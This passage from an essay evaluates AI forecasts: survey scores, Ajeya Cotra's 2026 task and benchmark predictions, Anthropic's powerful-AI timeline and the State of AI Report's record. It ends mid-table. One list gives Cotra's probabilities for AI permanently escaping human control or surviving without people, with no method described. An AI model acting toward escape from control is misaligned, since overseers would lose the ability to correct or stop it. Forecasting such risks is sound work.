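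### OpenAI's risk levels

Four more questions were about OpenAI's risk ratings. In 2023 OpenAI began rating the risk its models posed before any safeguards as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher rating in each area by the end of 2025.

| Area of risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
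| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not scored | – |

OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, so that question has no outcome. The average for the other three is

(0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 ≈ 0.26

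which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

Three questions are a very small sample, and these were close to a single test because they all depended on how quickly one company's models improved and how that company chose to rate them. The score of 0.26 isn't a sign of poor calibration. Even if the true probabilities had been exactly 60%, 30% and 65%, the expected average score would have been about 0.23.

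The result also depends on how the weapons question is resolved. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark it as ambiguous, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked those risks. Epoch AI's later analysis lists it as a yes. Without that question, the average for the other two is 0.14, which looks fairly good.

If yes is the right outcome, the respondents' mistake was to focus on one part of OpenAI's definition of a high risk. Many argued that models would struggle to come up with truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the definition also included a model that gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training in a relevant field, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that condition.

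### Short and long timelines

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups did about equally well. Across the five benchmarks, the average forecasting score was −0.014 for the short-timeline group and +0.059 for the longer-timeline group. Higher scores are better, and those on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

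This may be because higher forecasts were more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. On the other two benchmarks, the median forecast was already close, so forecasters had little to gain from being more optimistic or more cautious than the group.

The survey therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one group's date to the other's. AI Futures Project observed that, since respondents as a group were about right on benchmarks and their median date was 2030, a naive reading would put the world on track for 2030. But the same reasoning would also support the later dates that some respondents gave.

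People who disagree about AI timelines can still agree about next year's benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ a lot over how much one can learn from benchmark scores about progress towards human-level AI. Two such people could both correctly forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath and still disagree by ten years about when AI will do most jobs.

The good benchmark record may also reflect who chose to take part. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) says that in August 2025 he predicted, for another panel, a best FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel expected, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents had forecast almost exactly that score, months before Todd made his prediction. They were unusually optimistic about AI progress, and optimistic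 forecasts did well in 2025. They might have done much worse in a year of slower progress, even with the same skill.

### No question about memory

The survey had no questions directly about long-term memory or continual learning. All five of its benchmarks measure how well a system does separate tasks, and none measures whether it improves from one task to the next.

RE-Bench is the clearest example of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's starting score of 0.61 came from 128 separate half-hour attempts at each problem, each starting with an empty context window. Software then kept the best attempt. The model could not use anything from one attempt in the next, which is close to Patel's example of a saxophone lesson where every attempt is made by a new student. Scores like these can rise a lot without any progress on the problem he describes.

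Revenue growth provides almost no evidence about when continual learning will arrive. Companies would presumably pay more for an AI that learned their work, but revenue grew almost fivefold in a year when the released models' weights mostly stayed fixed. That growth is some evidence that AI doesn't need continual learning to be commercially useful.

### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. The announcement listed the survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenue, coding uplift and public opinion, and again did not mention memory. Some of the 2025 benchmarks were becoming too easy to be of much use. Todd reports that the best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026.

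Manifold, a play-money prediction market, copied several of the new questions. Its traders' odds are not the survey's medians, but they give some idea of what people expected.

One question asks for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2026. The best score at the start of the year was 154. The odds in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* imply a median of about 174. They probably date from early in the year, because traders still gave an almost 2% chance to a final score below 155. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The traders' median looked very accurate with a few weeks left, though a stronger model could still have raised the final figure. If Epoch AI changes the index, Lifland, who judges the question, may adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous.

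Another question concerns how fast METR's time horizon doubles. The judge takes every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record, fits a straight line to the logarithms of their time horizons, and calculates

doubling time = ln 2 / slope

Using all the record-setting models reduces the effect of one unusually high or low measurement. The odds in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* imply a median doubling time of about 3.9 months, or slightly more than eightfold growth in a year. The answer was still uncertain in early December, partly because METR had added tasks in November that were more open-ended. The rules allow an updated task set only if it is a clear successor, with tasks of comparable difficulty at the same length, so Lifland may find it hard to decide whether the new set qualifies.

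Forecasts of the time horizon itself went out of date quickly in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that began on 20 April, when the longest measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours among experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). According to Todd, a model released in April had already reached three hours.

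Revenue again grew faster than many people expected. If the three companies' combined revenue had doubled or tripled in 2026, as many respondents had assumed for 2025, it would have ended the year between $61 billion and $91 billion. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

The final figure will depend partly on accounting. Epoch AI points out that when a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full, and that OpenAI's usual method gave about $50 billion.

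The survey also asks forecasters to predict Americans' net sentiment about AI, which is the share who see more benefits than drawbacks minus the share who see more drawbacks, as measured by the year's last YouGov poll on the question. The odds in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* imply a median of about −14 percentage points and roughly an 85% chance of a negative result. This should be a better test of opinion about AI than the Gallup question, because respondents don't have to rank AI above every other national problem to express a view of it.

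## Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025, published a new set of forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in mid-January 2026. They covered a wider range of questions than the survey, and she checked on many of them in August.

Cotra's 2025 forecasts placed third, but she had reservations about them. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, even though she had answered a week before OpenAI announced o3. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low, and only slightly above the group's median.

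### Ten tasks in five fields

For 2026, Cotra chose five fields and named an easier and a harder task in each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. If those probabilities were right, AI would manage around four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. For tasks that are expensive to test, she planned to rely on the judgment of friends who know current AI well.

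In her August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra calls a prediction "falsified" when AI has done the task. That word is confusing for the easier tasks, which she expected AI to do, so the table uses "done" instead.

| Task | Chance | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done | Done |
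| Win as often as a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done | Probably not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not done | Probably not done |
| Make a fairly coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Unclear, but close | Unclear |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that Cotra could not easily tell from a festival entry | 20% | Not done | Probably not done |
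| Make a simple visual novel (a choose-your-own-adventure game) with two hours of play | 80% | Probably done | Probably done |
| Make a text adventure or visual novel as good as some of Cotra's favorites | 20% | Not done | Probably not done |
| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done | Done |
| Write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish | 20% | Unclear | Probably done |

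The December verdicts are rough judgments. The new evidence is about games and mathematics, so the other six rows mostly repeat Cotra's view from August.

### Why a video game can test learning

Cotra cares about games mainly because they are a good way to measure in-context learning. She wants to know how much an agent can improve over several hours by trying things out, without game-specific software. Her conditions therefore rule out fine-tuning and allow only a "generic scaffold" (general-purpose software around the model).

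The choice of software can matter more than the choice of model. *Twin* (2026) tested one model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. A high score means clearing each game in as few actions as a person playing it for the first time. The model scored 7.8% when it played directly, 61.1% inside an ordinary coding agent, and 93.3% when the agent also wrote a simulation of each game in code and checked it against what happened. That last setup is designed for unknown games in general rather than any particular game, so fair judges could disagree about whether it is generic.

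### Pokémon and the memorized walkthrough

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, and Claude Fable 5 finished its remake, FireRed, in June after about 50 hours of play. Cotra thought a typical ten-year-old would take about as long. She says the Opus 4.7 run took about 112,000 steps, but that figure may belong to an older model, because *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* gives the same figure for the months that Opus 4.5 spent lost in a single building.

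Cotra thinks the fairest comparison between a child and an AI is the computation each needs to reach the same result. She estimates that a child's brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model does about 4 × 10¹¹ for each token. To use as much computation as the child, the model would have to process

10¹⁵ / (4 × 10¹¹) = 2,500 tokens per second

for as long as the child plays. A blogger called qingze ran Fable 5 on FireRed for 6 hours and 45 minutes, and it wrote about 513,000 tokens, or 21 a second. That is less than 1% of the child's rate. The true gap is smaller, perhaps much smaller, because the model also has to read screenshots and notes at every turn.

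The comparison also leaves out everything before the game starts. By Greenblatt's figures, a large training run uses thousands of times as much computation as a human lifetime, and a model's training data includes guides to Pokémon. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze found that Fable 5 had written down an errand involving "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel.

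In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze tested how much such knowledge helped by giving the same model, Fable 5, a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026 that was probably almost absent from its training data. The model had 2,000 actions in each game.

| | FireRed | Unfamiliar game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play | 2.5 to 3 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Time taken | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
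| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |

In the unfamiliar game, Fable 5 took roughly nine to thirteen times as long as a person would. It did learn some things. After losing a battle, it wrote a plan for the rematch in its notes and won. But it walked past a Pokémon Center and, hours later, could not work out where the building was when a character sent it there. Each game was run only once, and the new game's first maze is harder than FireRed's opening, so lack of knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

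Cotra's forecast came true as written, since she excluded guides only for Slay the Spire 2. But a ten-year-old would probably have beaten Fable 5 at the fan-made game, and that comparison is closer to what she wanted to measure.

Better memory was only part of the reason Opus 4.7 succeeded where earlier models had failed. It could finally see the floor switches in the last cave, and it abandoned failing approaches sooner. The software had also changed to let the model save screenshots and press more buttons per turn. One viewer recalled that the previous model, Opus 4.6, had once written a useful note on what the switches looked like, then deleted it while tidying its notes.

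### Learning unfamiliar games

Later results on less familiar games were more encouraging. In July, Epoch AI found little sign that models improved with practice at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which players pursue up to 21 objectives. Models' scores after eight practice games were about the same as their scores without practice, or lower. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without it in one setting, and other leading models completed two to three more.

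GPT-6 Astra scored higher on average than the median human tester. Its sudden jump in performance involved a single overpowered card, which the best human player had also used and Epoch AI has since banned. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels.

The top human players still scored higher than any of the agents on *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which used newly designed text games with strange or counterintuitive rules. Agents could learn more from complete records of their earlier attempts than from summaries, which agrees with what Asawa and colleagues found on longer sequences of work.

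By late 2026, leading models could learn some unfamiliar games about as well as an ordinary person. This is better evidence of learning from experience than finishing Pokémon, though it is far from learning Patel's editing job over six months.

### Slay the Spire 2

In Slay the Spire 2, the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. Difficulty levels range from Ascension 0 to Ascension 10. Cotra's January forecast required a win rate "comparable to a top player". In August she described the comparison as a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is an easier target.

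At that point she relied mainly on *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Its agent starts each decision with a fresh prompt, to which the software adds the rules, summaries of past games and strategic advice that seem relevant. At Ascension 0, the agent won three of ten games without the stored material and six of ten with the strategic advice. Adding summaries of past games did not change the number of wins. With so few games, even the apparent benefit of the advice could easily be chance. The software was also built for this game, which Cotra's conditions forbid. She notes that the agent lost all 21 games at Ascension 2.

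By October, AI systems were much better at the game. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports results from a benchmark covering the original game and its sequel. The leading models won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. The developer of Slay the Spire 2 says humans win 16% of games at Ascension 0, the easiest setting, though that includes casual players. A top player with only 50 hours of practice might not win very often at the hardest setting either, so "probably not done" is less certain than it was in August.

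Specially trained systems already play both Slay the Spire games at a very high level. Kaneko (2026), in *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生*, describes AlphaDefect, which wins 80% of its games at Ascension 10 after training on 14.2 billion decisions. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes an engine for the original game that trained on 13.8 million games and won 90 out of 100 at a very high difficulty. If a game takes an hour, a person plays 50 in 50 hours, and the engine trained on about 276,000 times as many. Cotra's ban on fine-tuning excludes such systems because they show what AI can learn from enormous experience rather than how quickly it learns.

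### Mathematics, parties and videos

Several AI systems completed the easier mathematics task in July 2026 by getting perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. On the harder task, AI agents had resolved more than a dozen open questions by August, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Cotra was ready to count this task as done until readers objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, and decided that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit".

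The case became stronger in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The result is far above the standard of an ordinary paper in a top journal. But because it was joint work, a strict judge could still say that AI did not write the paper from scratch.

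The birthday party is unclear for a different reason. Cotra thought all the components seemed to exist, but she had not seen anyone combine them. She asked two AI models to help her judge the tasks. Claude Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone publishing an account of it. OpenAI's Sol gave the opposite answer, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's. She was far more confident that no AI had organised a wedding, because people would pay for that service and she expected she would have heard about the first one.

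Fable also judged at first that AI had already made the short video. When Cotra asked both models to find the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She expected AI to make the short video by the end of the year. She would not have been very surprised if it also made the ten-minute film, and thought in retrospect that she had set the two video tasks too close together.

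### Scoring the ten tasks

A task gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it went the way Cotra thought more likely. That is (0.8 − 1)² for an easier task that AI can do, or (0.2 − 0)² for a harder one that it can't. A task that went the way she thought less likely gets 0.64.

Counting the August verdicts as final, seven tasks had gone as she expected. AI had done three of the easier ones, including the visual novel, and had not done four of the harder ones. The average for all ten depends on the party, the short video and the mathematics paper. If all three also go as expected, it is

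(7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.04

and if all three are surprises, it is

(7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.22

The score is 0.10 if one of the ten tasks goes the less likely way and 0.16 if two do. These scores beat the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect two tasks to go the less likely way, for a score of 0.16.

If the paper counts as done, the range narrows to 0.10–0.22. If a judge also rejected the visual novel, the worst case could rise to 0.28. Cotra suspected that the commercial games she was relying on took more human work than a single prompt.

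Ten tasks are too few to judge her calibration well. Even if 80% and 20% were exactly right and the tasks were independent, all ten would go as expected only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and three or more would go against expectation about 32% of the time. The average also doesn't show the direction of her mistakes. If AI can write the paper but can't organise the party, she was too cautious about mathematics and too optimistic about logistics, and the two errors add up instead of cancelling out.

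### The numerical forecasts

Cotra also gave medians for five quantities, and 20th and 80th percentiles for all but the Epoch Capabilities Index. She should expect about 60% of outcomes to fall between those percentiles.

| Quantity, end of 2026 | Starting value | Median | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | About 12 hours in February, with a very wide margin of error |
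| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | None given | 174 in November |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | $100 billion by July for OpenAI and Anthropic alone |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% | Due in December |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points | Depends on a poll near the end of the year |

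**Time horizon.** Cotra abandoned her median forecast after less than two months. METR, where she had started working, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She raised her guess to over 100 hours.

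Cotra traced the mistake to her choice of trend. The possible trends give very different results for the end of 2026 when they start from five hours.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | About 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised the result slightly. She concluded that she would have done better to use only the previous year.

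It may not be possible to score the forecast exactly. In May, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, still gave 12 hours as the latest figure. Cotra's median was above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, and results on the tasks added in November may not be comparable with her forecast.

Her March post also pointed out that very long projects usually break down into shorter pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and kept good enough records, a team of them might make progress on a project of any length without any one agent remembering the whole. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that tickets and task lists don't capture. But she thought it might work surprisingly well for a lot of software. If so, AI could take over long projects before it could learn from experience as an employee does.

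**Epoch Capabilities Index.** The best score had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra added a year's growth to 154. The record in November was 174, a rise of 20 points instead of the 15 she expected. At the rate Epoch AI measured from September 2024, 14 points a year, a 20-point rise would take about 17 months. Traders on Manifold did better than Cotra, with odds that implied a median of 174.

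Cotra also used the index to forecast individual benchmarks. She expected a score of around 80% on FrontierMath's first three tiers. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the harder fourth tier.

**Revenue.** Cotra described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure. A fivefold increase would have been about $152 billion. The final total will probably be above her median, so she again looks too cautious about revenue, but this time it will probably fall comfortably within her range.

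### What faster progress meant for her larger forecasts

In August Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the task milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected in January, a speed at which a year's expected progress would take eight or nine months. She based the estimate on her overall impression and did not calculate it from the ten tasks. Progress was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in games and game design, and roughly on track in logistics and video.

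Her January post had also given probabilities for four much larger changes by the end of 2026:

- 10% for nearly full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed
- 5% for AI that beats the best human expert in every field
- 2.5% for AI that could survive and grow without people
- 0.5% for AI that had permanently escaped human control

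Some other forecasters told her 10% was a bit high. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought it was about right again. But in August she did not think early success on the smaller tasks meant she should automatically raise these probabilities.

She gave two reasons. First, she had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. The results across fields fit this well, since AI did best in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and made less progress on parties and weddings, where it has to deal with other people. Second, people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic about AI. If they were right, some of the faster progress only made up for initial probabilities that were too high.

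If none of the four changes happens by the end of December, her forecasts for them will have an average Brier score of about 0.003. This excellent score would be almost no evidence about her judgment, because anyone who gave all four a probability of zero would score even better.

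## Predictions published without probabilities

Cotra attached a probability or a range to most of her forecasts, so readers can score them. Companies and commentators more often name an event and a date without saying how sure they are. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic wrote in a blog post that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

### What Anthropic predicted

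The blog post summarized Anthropic's advice to the White House on a national AI plan. "Powerful AI" is Amodei's term for a system that would:

- be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels
- do anything a person can do remotely on a computer, better than the most capable people
- work alone for hours, days or weeks, and ask questions when necessary
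- run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt examined the forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and found that Anthropic had been more cautious elsewhere. In the advice itself, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the essay that the blog post cites for the forecast, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

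That same month, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei expressed "70 or 80 percent confidence" that such AI would arrive in two, three or maybe four years. But four years runs to March 2029, so this doesn't show how confident he was about early 2027.

Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 meant a probability of about 50%, which would give a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the prediction comes true. If Anthropic meant 75%, the score would be 0.56 if the prediction fails. Greenblatt's own estimate was about 6%, which would score 0.004 if powerful AI does not arrive by then and 0.88 if it does.

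To make the forecast checkable, he replaced the description with three kinds of work that powerful AI should be able to take over:

- virtually all AI research
- virtually all the remote research at any one company in most scientific fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. He thought AI research would be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

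### Working backwards from March 2027

If Anthropic was right, the world needed to know well before July 2027. Greenblatt therefore worked out what should happen earlier if powerful AI finished training at the start of March 2027. He took the order of events from AI 2027, in which he placed powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had it in June 2025, which left 27 months of the scenario to fit into 17 real months:

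17 / 27 ≈ 0.6

So each remaining stage had to take about 60% as long as in the scenario. The last column gives rough judgments based on public evidence.

| Date | Research engineers' speed with AI | What AI can do | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | – | Met, according to staff |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day | Met |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Usually completes two-week tasks | Speed probably met, task length unclear |
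| September 2026 | 5x | Usually completes tasks of many months | Unclear |
| October or November 2026 | – | Usually writes huge, easily checked programs from scratch | Probably met |
| December 2026 | – | Does virtually all research engineering | No public sign of it |
| February 2027 | – | Does virtually all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | – | Qualifies as powerful AI | Not yet due |

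The task lengths refer to ordinary engineering work inside an AI company. Greenblatt guessed that AI's time horizon there was about half as long as on METR's tasks. Halving METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February gives six hours, slightly less than a working day, and later models were stronger. The June milestone would need about 160 hours on METR's tasks, ten times the length at which METR considered its measurements reliable before November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

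The speed-ups are also hard to judge. Anthropic published a figure of 4x in April, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what it means. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast. Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if that were true. Kwa's estimate of roughly 2.5x for researchers is more cautious but still close to the June milestone.

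Greenblatt himself had expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row, mainly because METR's long-run trend pointed to an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. A model released in April reached that about eight months early. By then he had nearly doubled his probability, from about 15%, that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, mostly because of what he saw in the first months of 2026. In his April post for Redwood Research, he wrote that he had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long. In his own tests, AI had done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, though the code was poor.

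He had also doubted that AI would greatly speed up its own development before it automated engineering. He estimated that even if engineers worked ten times as fast, AI progress might be only about 70% faster. METR's November figures imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 70% faster, which by his estimate suggests that its engineers were already working about ten times as fast, well past the September milestone. In 2025 he had given about a 15% chance to a speed-up of more than tenfold by the end of 2026.

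This is weak evidence, because METR's estimate is very uncertain and AI may be helping with parts of research other than engineering. But Lifland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, judging the acceleration to be five months ahead of AI 2027. If the scenario's powerful AI arrived five months earlier, it would come in April 2027, which Greenblatt would still count as early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

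In December 2026, Anthropic's forecast therefore looked much more plausible than Greenblatt had expected, though it still seemed more likely to fail than to come true. Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and powerful AI is a harder milestone. AI had clearly met one part of the definition of powerful AI by proving unsolved theorems. But if Patel was right that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor, AI still fell short of the best people at some remote jobs.

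Greenblatt, not Anthropic, set the intermediate milestones. He assumed fairly smooth progress, so a missed milestone could mean that his reconstruction was wrong rather than Anthropic's forecast. The milestones are useful mainly because he wrote down in advance how he would react to them. If AI clearly met the June milestones, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the milestones implied, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, while Anthropic should probably expect it later.

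### The share of code that AI writes

Amodei made one nearer prediction at the same event in March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" with AI "writing essentially all of the code". He expected human programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

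The 90% prediction came due by 10 September 2025, but Amodei had not said whose code he meant or how to count it.

| Which code | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | About 40%, or 20–25% of code in production | False |
| Code added to Anthropic's shared codebases | About 50% | False |
| The same, for certain teams at Anthropic | About 90% | True for a minority of teams |
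| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Perhaps true |

The worldwide figures are very rough. The Information got them by asking Claude, which drew on industry surveys and gave the prediction an F. The other figures come from Greenblatt's analysis in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff.

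In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not all. News articles repeated the first answer. Greenblatt's reading seems fairer, because few people would count a throwaway script as part of a company's code.

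Greenblatt interpreted Amodei's original remark as a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42. He also thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one "bit", where one bit means giving twice as much probability to what actually happened. On this interpretation Amodei gave the prediction a 35% chance of failing, so Greenblatt must have had in mind a little over 70%.

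The prediction may have been only months early. Greenblatt expected AI to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. But someone who runs a coding tool is not a typical programmer. In June, Amodei wrote only that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". His twelve-month prediction can't be proved wrong, because he said "may".

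Even if known exactly, the share of code written by AI would be a poor measure of productivity. In autumn 2025, AI was writing about half of Anthropic's shared code, but staff reported working only 20–40% faster.

### Later dates from Anthropic's chief executive

Amodei's more recent dates are somewhat later and no more precise. Semafor reported that he argued in a January 2026 essay that powerful AI could be two years away, or about January 2028. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with more computing power for "only a year or two longer", or until mid-2027 to mid-2028. That is about a year later than Anthropic's original dates.

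By autumn, Amodei was more worried about the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He wanted companies to slow down, ideally gaining an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability. In November, he proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If companies do slow down, he could reasonably blame a missed date on the slowdown, as Kokotajlo could.

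Anthropic's safety policy has a more precise threshold for faster progress, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

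### The State of AI Report's record

One forecast can't show whether a forecaster is any good, but the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended with up to ten predictions for the following year since 2018. Each prediction is supposed to name an event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later, the authors grade it as a hit, a partial or a miss and give a one-line reason, without editing the original wording.

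They have graded 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is

33 / 69 ≈ 48%

or, with half credit for partials,

(33 + 6.5) / 69 ≈ 57%

A partial is a prediction that was roughly right but failed a specific condition, for example because the predicted trend came from a different company. These grades depend heavily on judgment, and the source advises readers to be suspicious of them. They matter most for the 2025 predictions, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate for that year is 20% if partials count as misses and 45% if each counts as half a hit.

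Among predictions from 2018 to 2024, those about companies' products and behavior did best, scoring 75% with half credit for partly correct predictions. Research scored 63%, hardware 44%, and geopolitics and investment 38% each, though the last two categories had only four predictions each. Many of the misses were too early. One prediction from 2018 was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It was self-graded as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

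State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* argues that 50% is the wrong benchmark, because most of the report's predictions were about unusual events. Some were, such as the 2020 prediction that attention-based networks, the kind behind today's language models, would move into computer vision and achieve the best results there. But *The Calls We Got Right* also includes a much safer prediction of limited progress on global AI governance. It counts Anthropic's $450 million fundraising as proof that investors put over $100 million into "dedicated AI alignment organisations", which is generous because Anthropic also builds and sells AI models.

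The record doesn't show how many hits a person with no special insight would have had. If events like these happen 20% of the time, such a person would expect about 14 hits from 69 predictions, and the actual 33 is excellent. If they happen half the time, that person would expect 34 or 35, and 33 is ordinary. Adding ten predictions that were almost certain to come true would have raised the strict hit rate from 48% to 54%.

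### Equal hit rates and unequal skill

Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Tom, each publish ten predictions, and each gets five right. Ines predicts unusual events and privately thinks each has a 50% chance. Tom predicts common events and is 90% sure of each.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
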